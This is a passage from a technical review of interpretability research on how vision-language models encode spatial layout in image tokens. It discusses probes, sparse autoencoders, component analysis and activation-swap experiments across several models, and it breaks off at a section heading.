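*Into the Rabbit Hull* gives the most detailed image-token results on spatial features, using a dictionary of 32,000 features for the vision encoder DINOv2. Three features were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. These features encode a patch's own position but not how objects are arranged.

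The paper also describes "Elsewhere" features, which come closer to information about the scene. One of them is active on the patches around a rabbit but not on the rabbit itself, and it disappears when the researchers remove the rabbit from the picture. The background patches must therefore hold information about an object they don't show, which breaks the usual assumption that a feature describes the token it is active on. A heatmap of this feature could easily mislead someone into thinking the encoder relies on the scenery. The feature indicates that there is a rabbit somewhere else, but it has not been shown to indicate on which side.

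Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looked for spatial features inside a full vision-language model, LLaVA-More. They took autoencoders built for its language model and adapted them to LLaVA-More's vectors. The adapted autoencoders left 3.7% of the variance unexplained when trained on image tokens, compared with 0.5% when trained on text tokens. The image-token features also shifted a lot in early layers, so they continued with the text-token version.

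They then searched for features that became more active on questions with words like "left" or "behind", and discarded those that stopped responding when a neutral prompt replaced the question. To test a feature with direction v (scaled to length one), they removed it from the vector y of every text token:

y → y − (yᵀv)v

Removing one feature lowered accuracy on questions about the matching spatial relation by 15.5 points for "above", 10.2 for "at the right side of" and 9.1 for "left of". Accuracy on general yes/no questions fell by less than one point, and removing random features had little effect. This is good evidence that the one model tested uses these features. The experiment left the image tokens unchanged, so it shows how the text side handles a relation but not where in the image tokens the relation came from.

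### Where single-token readouts work and where they fall short

These methods work for many properties. As the table shows, colour and material can be read from an object's own tokens with high accuracy, and material often depends on visible texture. In the nine LatentLens combinations, 70–75% of interpretations referred to something directly visible in the patch. For a question such as "What colour is the plate?", decoding the plate's tokens is a sensible place to start.

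Position is harder to read, partly because often no single word describes it. The green square in the three-squares picture is to the right of the red one and to the left of the blue one. Its tokens have to support both answers, so neither "left" nor "right" alone would be a correct label. A researcher could compare the ranks of the two words, as Veikherman and colleagues do with colours. But if "left" ranks higher for a token, that token might encode the left side of the picture, the left end of the row or the left edge of an object. A sparse autoencoder doesn't rely on the vocabulary, but a person or another model still has to work out what each feature means.

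The word lists lean towards objects. Nouns made up 45–50% of the closest matches in LatentLens, though Krojer and colleagues say this may partly reflect their collection of descriptions, which emphasises things over relations. In another test, they trained a connector to answer "Where is the [object]?" with only "top" or "bottom", instead of to write captions. The share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and none of the closest words matched those of the original model. The few that still fitted were generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". They conclude that readable tokens require training on a language task like captioning. A model can therefore learn from a purely spatial task without its image tokens coming to resemble descriptive words.

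The other difficulty is that a token's closest word doesn't show what many tokens encode together. Cui and colleagues found ordering information spread over background tokens with all 15 realistic backgrounds they tried. A patch of sky could decode as "sky" and still contribute to that signal. In the thin toy case, the top word might be "sky" on all sixteen tokens, even though the side can nearly always be read from them together.

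This could matter for methods that discard tokens to save computation. *TORINO* (2026) merges or prunes image tokens whose autoencoder features overlap, and its coarser features group tokens from the same object or region. Two patches of blank wall could look redundant by that measure even if the model relies on their different positions.

Shape lies somewhere between colour and layout in how much of the image it depends on. Veikherman and colleagues point out that a small patch from the middle of a red wooden table shows its colour and material, but telling a round table from a rectangular one requires its outline. Shape was the hardest of the three attributes in both models. Judging whether a cat is to the left of a dog requires evidence about two regions and the relation between them. Veikherman and colleagues note that their probe would need new components defined over several regions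 to do this.

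## Reading position across the whole image

A probe trained on data from only a few tokens can cover a whole picture. Cui and colleagues found the strips this way. Other researchers have searched large collections of tokens for shared directions, compared tokens in pairs, or averaged many tokens before reading them.

### The position probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the image tokens as they leave the projector, before the language backbone has processed them.
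2. In 90 pictures, keep only the tokens that show an object, and label each one left, middle or right. Vertical rows get a separate probe for top, middle and bottom.
3. Train a linear classifier on these vectors. For a token with vector h, it computes three scores, Wh + b, and converts them into probabilities that add up to one.
4. Test the classifier on the object tokens of 30 other pictures.
5. Apply it to every token, including the background, and map the probability of each label across the picture.

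In Qwen2-VL, each picture has three coloured squares that cover four tokens each, so 90 pictures provide 1,080 training vectors. Six colours can fill three places in 120 ways without repeats, which matches the total of 90 training and 30 test pictures. The test pictures therefore show new colour orders, but the squares are in the same three places.

The probes were nearly perfect on the test pictures. When the squares were in a horizontal row, the probes also tended to label the background above and below the left square "left", although their training data included no background tokens.

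The strips also appeared with coloured shapes, pictures of objects such as apples and keys, and the What'sUp composites. For the composites, the researchers used bounding boxes to find each object's tokens. The strips remained when realistic backgrounds replaced the plain canvas. When squares were placed on a diagonal, the strips were diagonal too, and the probe for Qwen2-VL-7B reached 100% accuracy. In grids of four or nine shapes, the position labels again spread to the surrounding tokens. Cui and colleagues show strips for both sizes of Qwen2-VL, for Qwen3-VL-8B and for Gemma-3-4b.

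A map like this always covers the whole picture, because the probe has no label for "no object here". Each token's three probabilities add up to one, so they average one third whatever the vectors contain, and the evidence is in how the labels are arranged.

### When the strips appear

To find out where the strips form, Cui and colleagues trained a new probe at each layer of the vision encoder. The table gives each probe's accuracy on held-out pictures and the average probability of the correct label on three groups of tokens: the squares, the background in the same columns, and everything else.

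| Model | Encoder layer | Accuracy | Square | Strip | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0 | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 5 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 10 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 29.4% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Gemma 3 has strips at layer 0, while Qwen2-VL's take five to ten layers to form, as expected from their different position encodings. At layer 5 in Qwen2-VL, the probe works almost as well on the background of a strip as on the square itself.

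In Gemma 3, strips appear at layer 0, before any attention has taken place, so they must reflect coordinates alone. The same probe should therefore produce strips on a blank image, whereas the probe for Qwen2-VL, which has a rotary encoder, should give every token in that image the same label. Running both probes on a blank image would be a simple way to check this account of how strips form.

### Place or order

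In the standard pictures, the left square is always at the same spot and always first in the row, so a probe can score perfectly by using either the square's place on the canvas or its order in the row. Cui and colleagues separated the two by shifting the row of three squares towards the left of the canvas in one layout and towards the right in the other. The last square of the left-hand layout is in the same place as the first square of the right-hand layout, so the correct label for that place is "right" in the left-hand layout and "left" in the right-hand one.

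The first test used one probe trained on both layouts together. A probe that could read only coordinates would have to give the shared place the same label in both layouts, so it could get at most five of the six squares right, or 83.3%. The second test used a probe trained on the left-hand layout and tested on the right-hand one, where chance is about 33%.

| Encoder layer | Gemma 3, trained on both | Gemma 3, transfer | Qwen2-VL, trained on both | Qwen2-VL, transfer |
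|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 17% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 1% | 81.3% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 2% | 99.9% | 49% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 10% | 99.4% | 36% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 8% | 99.2% | 59% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 9% | 98.4% | 60% |
| 30 | – | – | 99.9% | 33% |

With joint training, both models pass 99% at layer 10, so a square's vectors must contain information about the rest of the row. At layer 0, Gemma 3 scores just under the 83.3% ceiling for coordinates alone, as expected before any attention. Qwen2-VL is also below that ceiling at layer 5, with 81.3%, even though its strips are already clear, so a model can have strips before there is good evidence that it encodes order.

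A probe could get a perfect joint score even if the image tokens contain no abstract code for "third in the row". It could combine the coordinates with one further fact, such as whether there are other squares to the left. That combination would still be information about the scene, but it might not carry over to a new layout.

The probes mostly failed to transfer between layouts, and Cui and colleagues conclude that they had relied on absolute coordinates. A probe that had learned a steady scale from left to right would call all three shifted squares "right" and so get one in three correct. Probes on Gemma 3 scored much lower than that, while those on Qwen2-VL reached 60% at best. The joint probes could read order, so these failures don't show that it is missing. They show that a probe picks up absolute position when position and order always agree.

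The original position probe also learned from a single layout, so its strips may depend heavily on coordinates. The joint scores come from the squares' own tokens, so they don't show whether the background encodes order. To find out whether the strips affect the answer, the researchers had to swap them between pictures.

Photographs provide a less rigid test because the objects' positions vary. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a probe trained on What'sUp composites classified objects in COCO-spatial as left or right with 85.7% accuracy, so what it learned carries over to new scenes and objects. But the left-hand object in a pair is usually nearer the left edge of the photo, so the objects' coordinates could account for much of this score. A probe trained on COCO to tell left from right was only 60% accurate at telling above from below, where guessing would give 50%.

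### Position inside the language backbone

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) trained separate linear classifiers to predict which row and which column an image token comes from. They did this at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, using 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing.

The classifiers worked well in the early layers of the vision encoders, but most of the positional information had disappeared by the last layers. In the language backbone, accuracy started low and then rose quickly, peaking at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 13 in the 13B version and layer 7 in InternVL-3.5-8B. The four corners of the picture were still easy to identify after the projector. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the backbone uses them to determine where each row of the grid ends. They conclude that the backbone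 rebuilds position instead of relying on what the encoder provides.

This seems to contradict the nearly perfect probes of Cui and colleagues at the same point in the pipeline, but the models and the difficulty of the tasks differ. Telling apart three well-separated places takes much less precision than identifying one column out of 24, and a vector could lose its exact column while still indicating the left side of the picture. The backbone also has its own signal for each token's position in the sequence. A classifier could get the row and column from that signal without any position information from the encoder, so a peak in accuracy in the backbone doesn't show that the model has rebuilt the layout of the scene.

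Independent component analysis looks for position without a researcher choosing it as a target. Given a large set of vectors, it finds directions along which the vectors' scores are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B:

1. Run 740 COCO photographs through the model without any text.
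2. At each backbone layer, pool the image tokens from all the photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B has about 265 per picture, or 196,000 in total.
3. Extract 740 components and find the 100 tokens with the highest score on each.
4. Count a component as position-selective if the spread of those 100 tokens' coordinates (their standard deviation) is smaller than the region one image token covers. Count it as object-selective if most of them show the same category of object.

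Position-selective components became much more common in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL. They were rarer in Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5, and their share changed less from layer to layer. The increase in Qwen3-VL appeared with either 74 or 265 components and across five random starts, although individual components could change between runs.

The criterion requires the top tokens to all come from nearly the same spot. A component active along a whole column would probably fail it, so the count could miss the strips. Kitano and colleagues similarly say that Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5 may encode position in a more distributed form that the criterion doesn't capture. The analysis also ignores which tokens came from the same image so, like a sparse autoencoder, it can find only information held in individual tokens. The researchers say their results describe structure and don't show that the models use it.

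### Comparing tokens in pairs

A pairwise probe takes two tokens and predicts a relation between them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used one to test whether stand-alone vision encoders represent that two patches belong to the same object. Their best probe computes

P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

where x and y are the patch vectors, W₁ and W₂ project them into a much smaller space, and σ turns the result into a probability. A linear version, σ(Wx + Wy + b), did much worse, and a toy case shows why. Suppose patches of one object have the value +1 and patches of another have −1. For two patches of the same object, the sum is +2 or −2, and for a mixed pair it is 0. No single cutoff on the sum separates the mixed pairs from both kinds of matching pairs. The product does so easily, since it is +1 for every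 matching pair and −1 for every mixed one.

In DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. The probe reached 82.9% in CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA-1.5, but only 76.3% in MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, so the signal depends on how an encoder is trained.

Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses in DINOv2-Large and shuffled it among the patches of the same picture. The score for outlining individual objects (mean overlap with the true outlines) fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. They don't regard this as proof that the model's performance depends on binding.

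A single accuracy figure also hides how the signal changes with distance. Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well without ever linking distant ones. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured the probability that a probe assigns to "same object" for patches that do belong together, and fitted

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

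where d is the distance in patches. For DINOv3 on COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On another set of photographs, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches but 61.6% for those of 64 or more.

The part of the signal that doesn't fade with distance seems to reflect the object's class. The probes confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two of different classes, even when Singal compared pairs at matched distances. In a picture with two identical chairs, some of the "same object" signal may only indicate that both objects are chairs.

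These probes recover which patches go together, but not how they are arranged. Li and colleagues designed theirs to give the same output when x and y are swapped, which is right for "same object". A probe for "left of" must reverse its output when x and y are swapped, so it needs a different form. It could, for example, read the difference x − y, which changes sign with the swap.

### What averaging loses

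The easiest way to reduce a whole picture to one vector is to average all its image tokens. This can help when each token has a weak signal, as in the thin toy case. But averaging loses the signal's location, and opposite signals in two strips can cancel out.

It can also discard the arrangement itself. Suppose every token is exactly the sum of a content part and a position part, as in the formula of Kang and colleagues without its remainder. The average over all tokens is then

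mean(x) = mean(s) + P mean(ψ)

The position term is the same for every picture because every picture has the same grid. Reversing a red-green-blue row moves the content parts to new places but leaves their average unchanged. Without the remainder, the two pictures would have identical average vectors, and no readout could tell them apart. A readout that recovers the order from an average must therefore rely on the remainder, which means the model has already encoded some of the arrangement in the tokens' content.

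A learned summary token has a related weakness. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues argue that it summarises the whole image and dilutes the information about objects in the relations between patches. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues recovered far more binding information from the patch vectors than from the summary vector.

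Averaging only the tokens inside each object's outline avoids part of the problem, since each object keeps its own vector. But this requires knowing the outlines, and it leaves out the background, which may carry much of the layout signal.

### Three-dimensional layout

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, looked for a 3D map of the scene in the average of each object's tokens. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B short videos of coloured shapes on a floor, filmed by a moving camera. For each object, they averaged the tokens within its outline and over time.

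Reading positions directly from these averages hardly worked. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe identified an object's shape perfectly but predicted its horizontal coordinate x worse than always guessing the mean would (R² of −0.09). It did better on the z coordinate (R² of 0.28). The paper attributes this to depth cues, but in its scenes z is an object's height above the floor, which depends only on the object's size, so the probe may have read size instead.

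They then removed what each object looks like:

1. Average the vectors of one kind of object, such as a red cube, over many scenes with random layouts. The effects of position should cancel, leaving a vector for "red cube".
2. Find the main directions that these identity vectors span.
3. Remove those directions from every object's vector.

After this step, the three strongest remaining directions in the middle layers resembled the physical layout. To measure the match, Wang and Gao used the Dirichlet energy,

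E = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the vector of object i and the weight wᵢⱼ is larger the closer objects i and j are in the scene. A low value means that nearby objects have similar vectors, and the energy was lowest in the middle layers. But it depends only on distances, so a mirror image of the room would score just as well. It can show that the vectors capture what is next to what, but it can't show that they tell left from right.

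Adding the x direction of a probe to an object's tokens also moved the predicted x the expected way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control direction. However, the prediction came from the probe, not from the model's answers, so this is weak evidence that the model uses the map.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a probe could tell which of two objects is closer to the camera. They averaged the tokens inside each object's outline and trained the probe on the difference between the two averages. They balanced the training scenes so that neither an object's apparent size nor its height in the picture predicted the answer. In rendered scenes, the probe was more than 97% accurate at every backbone layer of Qwen3-VL-8B after the input. In photographs, accuracy ranged from 83% to 92%.

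To check whether the probe used the picture's content, the researchers replaced the photo with plain grey while keeping the question and the objects' token positions the same. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% on photographs where relying on height in the picture would select the wrong object. The two objects' positions alone were therefore not enough to explain the probe's original accuracy.

### Readable but unused

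A probe may succeed at reading out three-dimensional layout using only two-dimensional image coordinates, because in rendered scenes an object's place in the picture largely determines its place on the ground. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) therefore compared probes of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B with a baseline that received only exact pixel measurements. The probes recovered each object's position on the ground about as well as the baseline did. This shows that the picture's information reaches the language backbone, but not that the model has computed much beyond it. A position probe trained on three fixed places needs the same kind of comparison, because a baseline given only the column number would also score 100%.

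A model may also fail to use spatial information that its vectors contain. When Dan asked the two models to draw the scene from above, the depth-to-width ratios of their maps were only 0.25 and 0.31 times the true ratio, although the probes could recover the layout from the models' vectors.

Zou and Marttinen found the clearest gap between their probe's accuracy and the model's in rendered scenes where height in the picture suggested that the wrong object was closer. The probe read the correct depth order from Qwen3-VL-8B's object tokens in 99.0% of these scenes, but the model named the closer object in only 42.8%, which is below chance.

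## Swapping image tokens between two pictures

An activation swap tests whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. Researchers run the model on two pictures, copy some internal vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match the information in the copied vectors. Many call this an "interchange intervention" or "activation patching".

### The formula and the score

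Let x be the original input and x′ a counterfactual input that differs from it in one chosen respect. For a set S of tokens at one layer, the swap is

hᵢ(x) ← h_π(i)(x′) for every token i in S

where π(i) is the token in the counterfactual run that supplies the new vector. In most experiments this is the token at the same place, so π(i) = i. Tokens outside S keep their own vectors, and the remaining layers run as usual on the mixture.

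The experimenter decides in advance which answer the swap should produce. The original score for such experiments is the share of pairs in which the model gives that answer. Cui and colleagues instead average the probability of the predicted answer over all N pairs:

score = (1/N) Σ P(predicted answer after the swap)

This version registers partial shifts, but an average of 0.5 could mean either that every pair shifted halfway or that half of them flipped completely and the rest not at all.

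In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) also take into account how likely the predicted answer y′ was to begin with:

restoration = [P(y′ after the swap) − P(y′ given x)] / [P(y′ given x′) − P(y′ given x)]

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a value of 1 means it had the same effect as showing the model the other picture.

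### Working through the three squares

The original is the red-green-blue picture, and the question asks for the color of the square to the right of the green one, so the correct answer is blue. The counterfactual picture reverses the order to blue, green, red.

The swap gives the red and blue squares' tokens vectors for a square of the same colour that the vision encoder processed on the opposite side of the image. Tokens 61, 62, 73 and 74, which show the red square on the left of the original, receive the vectors of tokens 69, 70, 81 and 82 from the counterfactual run, where the red square is on the right. The blue square's tokens, on the right of the original, likewise receive the vectors of the blue square on the left of the counterfactual. The colour at every place therefore stays the same, and the swap leaves the green square's tokens unchanged.

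The swapped vectors sit at the original places in the sequence, so the language backbone's own position encoding still puts red before blue. This sets the vectors against the sequence, and different sources of order predict different answers:

| Source of the order | Swap the squares only | Swap whole strips |
|---|---|---|
| The squares' own vectors | Red | Red |
| Squares and background together | Blue or undecided | Red |
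| Places in the token sequence | Blue | Blue |

### Squares against strips

Cui and colleagues ran both swaps in five models, on coloured squares, coloured shapes, pictures of objects and the What'sUp composites. They used 100 pairs per setting and direction, or 50 for Pixtral-12B, and kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They swapped the vectors entering the language backbone and then, in separate runs, the vectors at each of its layers.

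In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Swapping the squares together with the background in their strips changed the answer to the predicted colour from the input embeddings up to about layer 24 of 28, by which point the information needed for the answer has reached the last prompt token. The same contrast appeared with realistic backgrounds and with squares on a diagonal, where swapping diagonal bands flipped the answer up to about layer 20.

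Square-only swaps did not reliably move the answer, but they probably did so for some pairs. The researchers compared results from 50 and 100 pairs, using the largest gap at any layer between the probabilities of the predicted and original answers. For square-only swaps in Qwen2-VL-7B, this gap differed between the two sets of results by a median of 0.044 and by as much as 0.19 in one condition. For strip swaps, the median difference was only 0.005 and the largest was 0.041, which suggests that the effect of square-only swaps varied more from pair to pair.

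A square-only swap also gives the model conflicting information. The red square's vectors come from the right of a picture, while the background above and below them still comes from the left. Because the answer doesn't flip, we know the squares' vectors don't outweigh the rest of the picture, but they may still hold information about order.

The strip swap is unlikely to have flipped the answer just by damaging the picture, because the experiment predicted one particular wrong colour. General damage should also push the model towards green or colours that aren't in the picture.

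### Counting the swapped tokens

The two swaps differ greatly in size. The table is calculated from the token counts and strip widths that Cui and colleagues list, assuming each strip runs the full height of the picture.

| Model | Image tokens | Two squares | Two strips | Share of picture in strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL | 144 | 8 | 96 | 67% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 256 | 18 | 96 | 38% |
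| Pixtral-12B | 225 | 8 | 60 | 27% |

In the Qwen models, each strip is four tokens wide, so three strips fill all twelve columns. Swapping two strips therefore replaces everything except the middle third of the picture. Moving from squares to strips adds background in line with the squares, but also makes the swap twelve times larger. In the copied toy case, where every token counts equally, reversing 8 tokens out of 96 would fail wherever those tokens were.

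Cui and colleagues don't report a control that swaps the same number of tokens chosen another way, so their result can't show that background in line with a square matters more than other background. It does support the claim that the outer thirds of the picture together carry enough information to determine the answer, and that the squares alone usually don't.

Strips this wide leave only 44 background tokens outside them, too few for a size-matched control. Strips two tokens wide would make one possible, because they contain only 48 tokens, 8 from the squares and 40 from the background above and below them. The control would swap the same 8 square tokens along with 40 background tokens from the columns on either side. If both swaps flipped the answer equally often, the number of tokens would explain the result better than their alignment.

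Gemma's results help a little, because they show that a swap can work without covering two thirds of the picture. Gemma's strips are no wider than the squares, and for squares in a horizontal row, swapping 38% of the picture was enough.

### Separating place from order

In the basic strip swap, a square's coordinates and its rank in the row change together. The red square's new vectors come from a square that was further right and also last in the row, so either change could have flipped the answer.

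Cui and colleagues therefore used shifted rows. Suppose the canvas has five places, numbered from the left. The original picture has red, green and blue at places 3, 4 and 5, and the question asks for the rightmost square. The counterfactual picture has blue, green and red at places 1, 2 and 3. After a swap of the red and blue strips, the vectors correspond to the following places and ranks:

| Square | Place on the canvas | Rank in its row |
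|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | Third |
| Green (not swapped) | 4 | Second |
| Blue | 1 | First |

A model that relies on coordinates should now answer green, because green has the highest place number. One that relies on rank should answer red. If the swap has no effect, the answer should stay blue.

When the researchers swapped the vectors that leave the vision encoder, the model gave substantial probability to both green and red. They conclude that the encoder provides both coordinates and rank and that the model uses both, which fits their probe results. These probabilities are averages across pictures, so they don't show whether the model split its probability between the two answers on each picture or relied on coordinates for some pictures and rank for others.

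### Swapping only the position code

The strip swap replaces everything in a vector, including any traces of what surrounded the square. A separate team, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), made a narrower change in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the column positions that the vision encoder assigns to the patches, so each patch had the column it would have if the picture were flipped horizontally.

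They compared each model's answers with its answers for pictures that were actually flipped. On left-right questions from CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs, the answers matched 93.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Without the mirroring, the answers matched 6–20% of the time.

Mirroring the column positions inside the language backbone changed at most 2.8% of the left-right answers that a model had given correctly for both the original and the flipped picture. This test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL, because mirroring barely changes the backbone's rotary angles. Mirroring changes the angles much more in InternVL3, and its answers also stayed nearly constant. So in these models, information about left and right seems to come mostly from the vision encoder, as the strip swaps suggest for Qwen2-VL.

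The researchers also ran a kind of control that the strip swaps lack, scrambling the encoder's column positions in ways that were not mirror images. Scrambles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 60–74% of the answers, and scrambles that kept the order flipped 19–50%. The mirror flipped 84–96%. CV-Bench questions have two options, so any disruption strong enough to change an answer counts as a flip. On What'sUp photographs with four options, the mirror turned 72–95% of the answers into the opposite relation, which disruption alone would not easily explain.

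In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect came almost entirely from the 4 of the encoder's 32 blocks in which every patch can attend to the whole picture. Mirroring the positions in these 4 blocks flipped 95.4% of the answers, as many as mirroring them in all 32. Mirroring them in only the other 28 flipped 6.7%.

### Erasing the order

To find out whether the language backbone can work out the order itself, Cui and colleagues removed it from the vectors entering the backbone:

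1. Replace each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour that appears alone in the middle of a picture.
2. Replace all the background vectors with those from an empty picture.

The colours remain, but all three squares now have vectors from the same central position. The table gives accuracy before and after this erasure, with chance at 33%. The researchers don't report the accuracy after erasure for Qwen3-VL-8B.

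| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Suppose Qwen2-VL-7B works out the order in a fraction p of the squares pictures and guesses among the three colours in the rest. Then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.60, which gives p = 0.40. The same calculation gives only about 15% for pictures of objects. The 19% for Qwen2-VL-2B is below chance, so the replacement vectors must have caused some other problem as well, perhaps with naming the objects.

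The erasure may also be less complete in Gemma 3, where even the background of an empty picture contains coordinates. The backbone could use them to work out where each square is.

The researchers then repeated the square-only swap between two runs with the order erased. At the input, this swap changes nothing because the red square has identical vectors in both runs, so any effect in a later layer must come from something the backbone has added. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the squares' tokens in middle layers, between about 11 and 20, flipped the answer. The backbone had therefore put its own ordering information on those tokens. When the researchers repeated the test with shifted rows and the order still erased, the model almost always gave the answer predicted by rank, so this signal reflects order much more than coordinates.

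Swapping eight tokens is enough to flip the answer when the rest of the picture has no conflicting information. The same swap usually fails in the intact picture, so it can't be failing just because eight tokens are too few. The other 136 tokens seem to outweigh the eight that were swapped.

These results are based on fewer pairs because the researchers could use only those that the impaired model still answered correctly. For diagonal rows, this left 18 to 46 pairs per direction. Under the same assumption about guessing, a third of the correct answers on squares pictures would have been lucky guesses.

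Cui and colleagues call the backbone's signal a backup, which fits experiments by Salazar and colleagues. In those experiments, models that normally took information straight from the image tokens switched to a route through the text tokens when the researchers blocked the direct one. Damaging a model can therefore reveal what it can do rather than what it usually does. The erased-order test shows that the backbone can produce an order of its own, but the square-only swaps in intact pictures suggest that this order normally has little influence.

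Cui, Yang and colleagues found an even weaker backup. When they removed the column information from the vision encoders of three models, accuracy on two-option left-right questions fell to 48–50%. Two of those models still answered correctly on a few dozen pictures in both orientations. Mirroring the backbone's token order and positions together flipped about 30% of those answers, so order and positions may contribute weakly.

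### Differences between models

Swapping strips flipped the answer in all five models, though in different layers and not for every arrangement.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the vectors that enter the backbone had no effect, but swaps from layer 1 onwards produced the flip. A swap at the input doesn't change the encoder features that this model adds in its first layers. Cui and colleagues could rule out that the backbone was creating the order at layer 1, because when the order was erased, the backbone's own signal appeared only in layers 12–23.

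In Pixtral-12B, by contrast, strip swaps flipped the answer only in layers 8–17, and only weakly for most vertical arrangements. After erasure, swapping the squares alone worked in the same layers. Cui and colleagues infer that Pixtral builds the order in its language backbone with little help from the encoder, which may also explain its low accuracy on the three-squares questions. Erasing the encoder's order also didn't consistently lower Pixtral's accuracy, which rose on shapes.

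If Pixtral's backbone wrote the order only onto the squares' tokens, swapping those tokens in layers 8–17 should also work in the intact picture, but it didn't. Some of the information is probably still in the background tokens. It is hard to say more from 50 pairs, especially since many of the answers could be guesses.

Gemma-3-4b is the exception for vertical arrangements, where the strips are rows. Swapping the rows at the vision encoder's output left the answer unchanged, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that the ordering information is missing there. But probes could read vertical position from Gemma's encoder, and the model answers 93–97% of above-below questions about squares correctly. The information may be present, with Gemma taking vertical order from somewhere else, possibly from each token's place in the sequence, since tokens in different rows are far apart in it. In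 support of this, the researchers found that vertical arrangements strengthened the ordering signal in the backbone's middle layers.

In other models, up-down answers also seem to depend less on the vision encoder than left-right answers do. When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the encoder's row positions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, 51–70% of up-down answers changed. Mirroring the column positions changed 88–95% of left-right answers. A strip experiment on horizontal rows alone would not show this difference.

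### Choosing which tokens to swap

Swapping a single vector is rarely enough to transfer visual information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pairs of images, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Swapping only the last prompt position, as is common in text models, did not work because the information was spread over many image tokens. Swapping all the image tokens recovered nearly the full effect. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), swapping the output of any single attention head in the vision encoder also had only a weak effect on answers about direction, but swapping a whole layer showed that the encoder does pass this information on.

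Swapping all the image tokens is therefore a sensible first test, because it shows the largest effect that swapping a smaller set could be expected to match. For layout, the next steps would be to swap the object tokens, then the background tokens alone, then strips of increasing height. Each swap needs to be compared with swaps of random token sets of the same size. Swapping tokens between two pictures with the same layout but different noise would show how much mixing two runs disturbs the model by itself.

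Researchers can also let the model's gradients pick the tokens. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, used this method to repair wrong answers about blurred, noisy or dark pictures. They scored each image token i by

rᵢ = (hᵢ(clean) − hᵢ(degraded)) · ∇ log P(a)

where a is the model's answer to the clean picture and the gradient is taken with respect to token i's vector in the degraded run. The score estimates how much replacing that one vector would raise the log probability of a. The researchers then replaced the highest-scoring tokens first and counted how many they needed to recover half of the answers that a full replacement recovers.

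In four models with a vision encoder, 12 to 23 tokens inside the encoder were enough. In random order, it took 4 to 15 times as many. Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder, and it needed 22 ranked tokens in an early backbone layer, compared with 53 in random order. The questions covered topics such as emotions, social relations and object location, so these counts don't carry over to the three squares. They do show that the size of a set is hard to interpret without knowing how its tokens were chosen. Cui and colleagues compared 8 tokens with 96 in Qwen2-VL, and the smallest set that flips the answer could lie anywhere between. Ranking the 96 tokens this way would also show whether the most influential ones are in the squares, along the strips or among a few outlier patches.

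A swap can also leave the answer unchanged because a programming error kept it from taking place, which looks the same as swapping tokens that don't matter. To catch such errors, Bhutani and colleagues checked that setting the chosen vectors to zero changed at least one answer, and that restoring all the clean vectors at the first possible point brought back the clean answer.

### Swapping part of a vector

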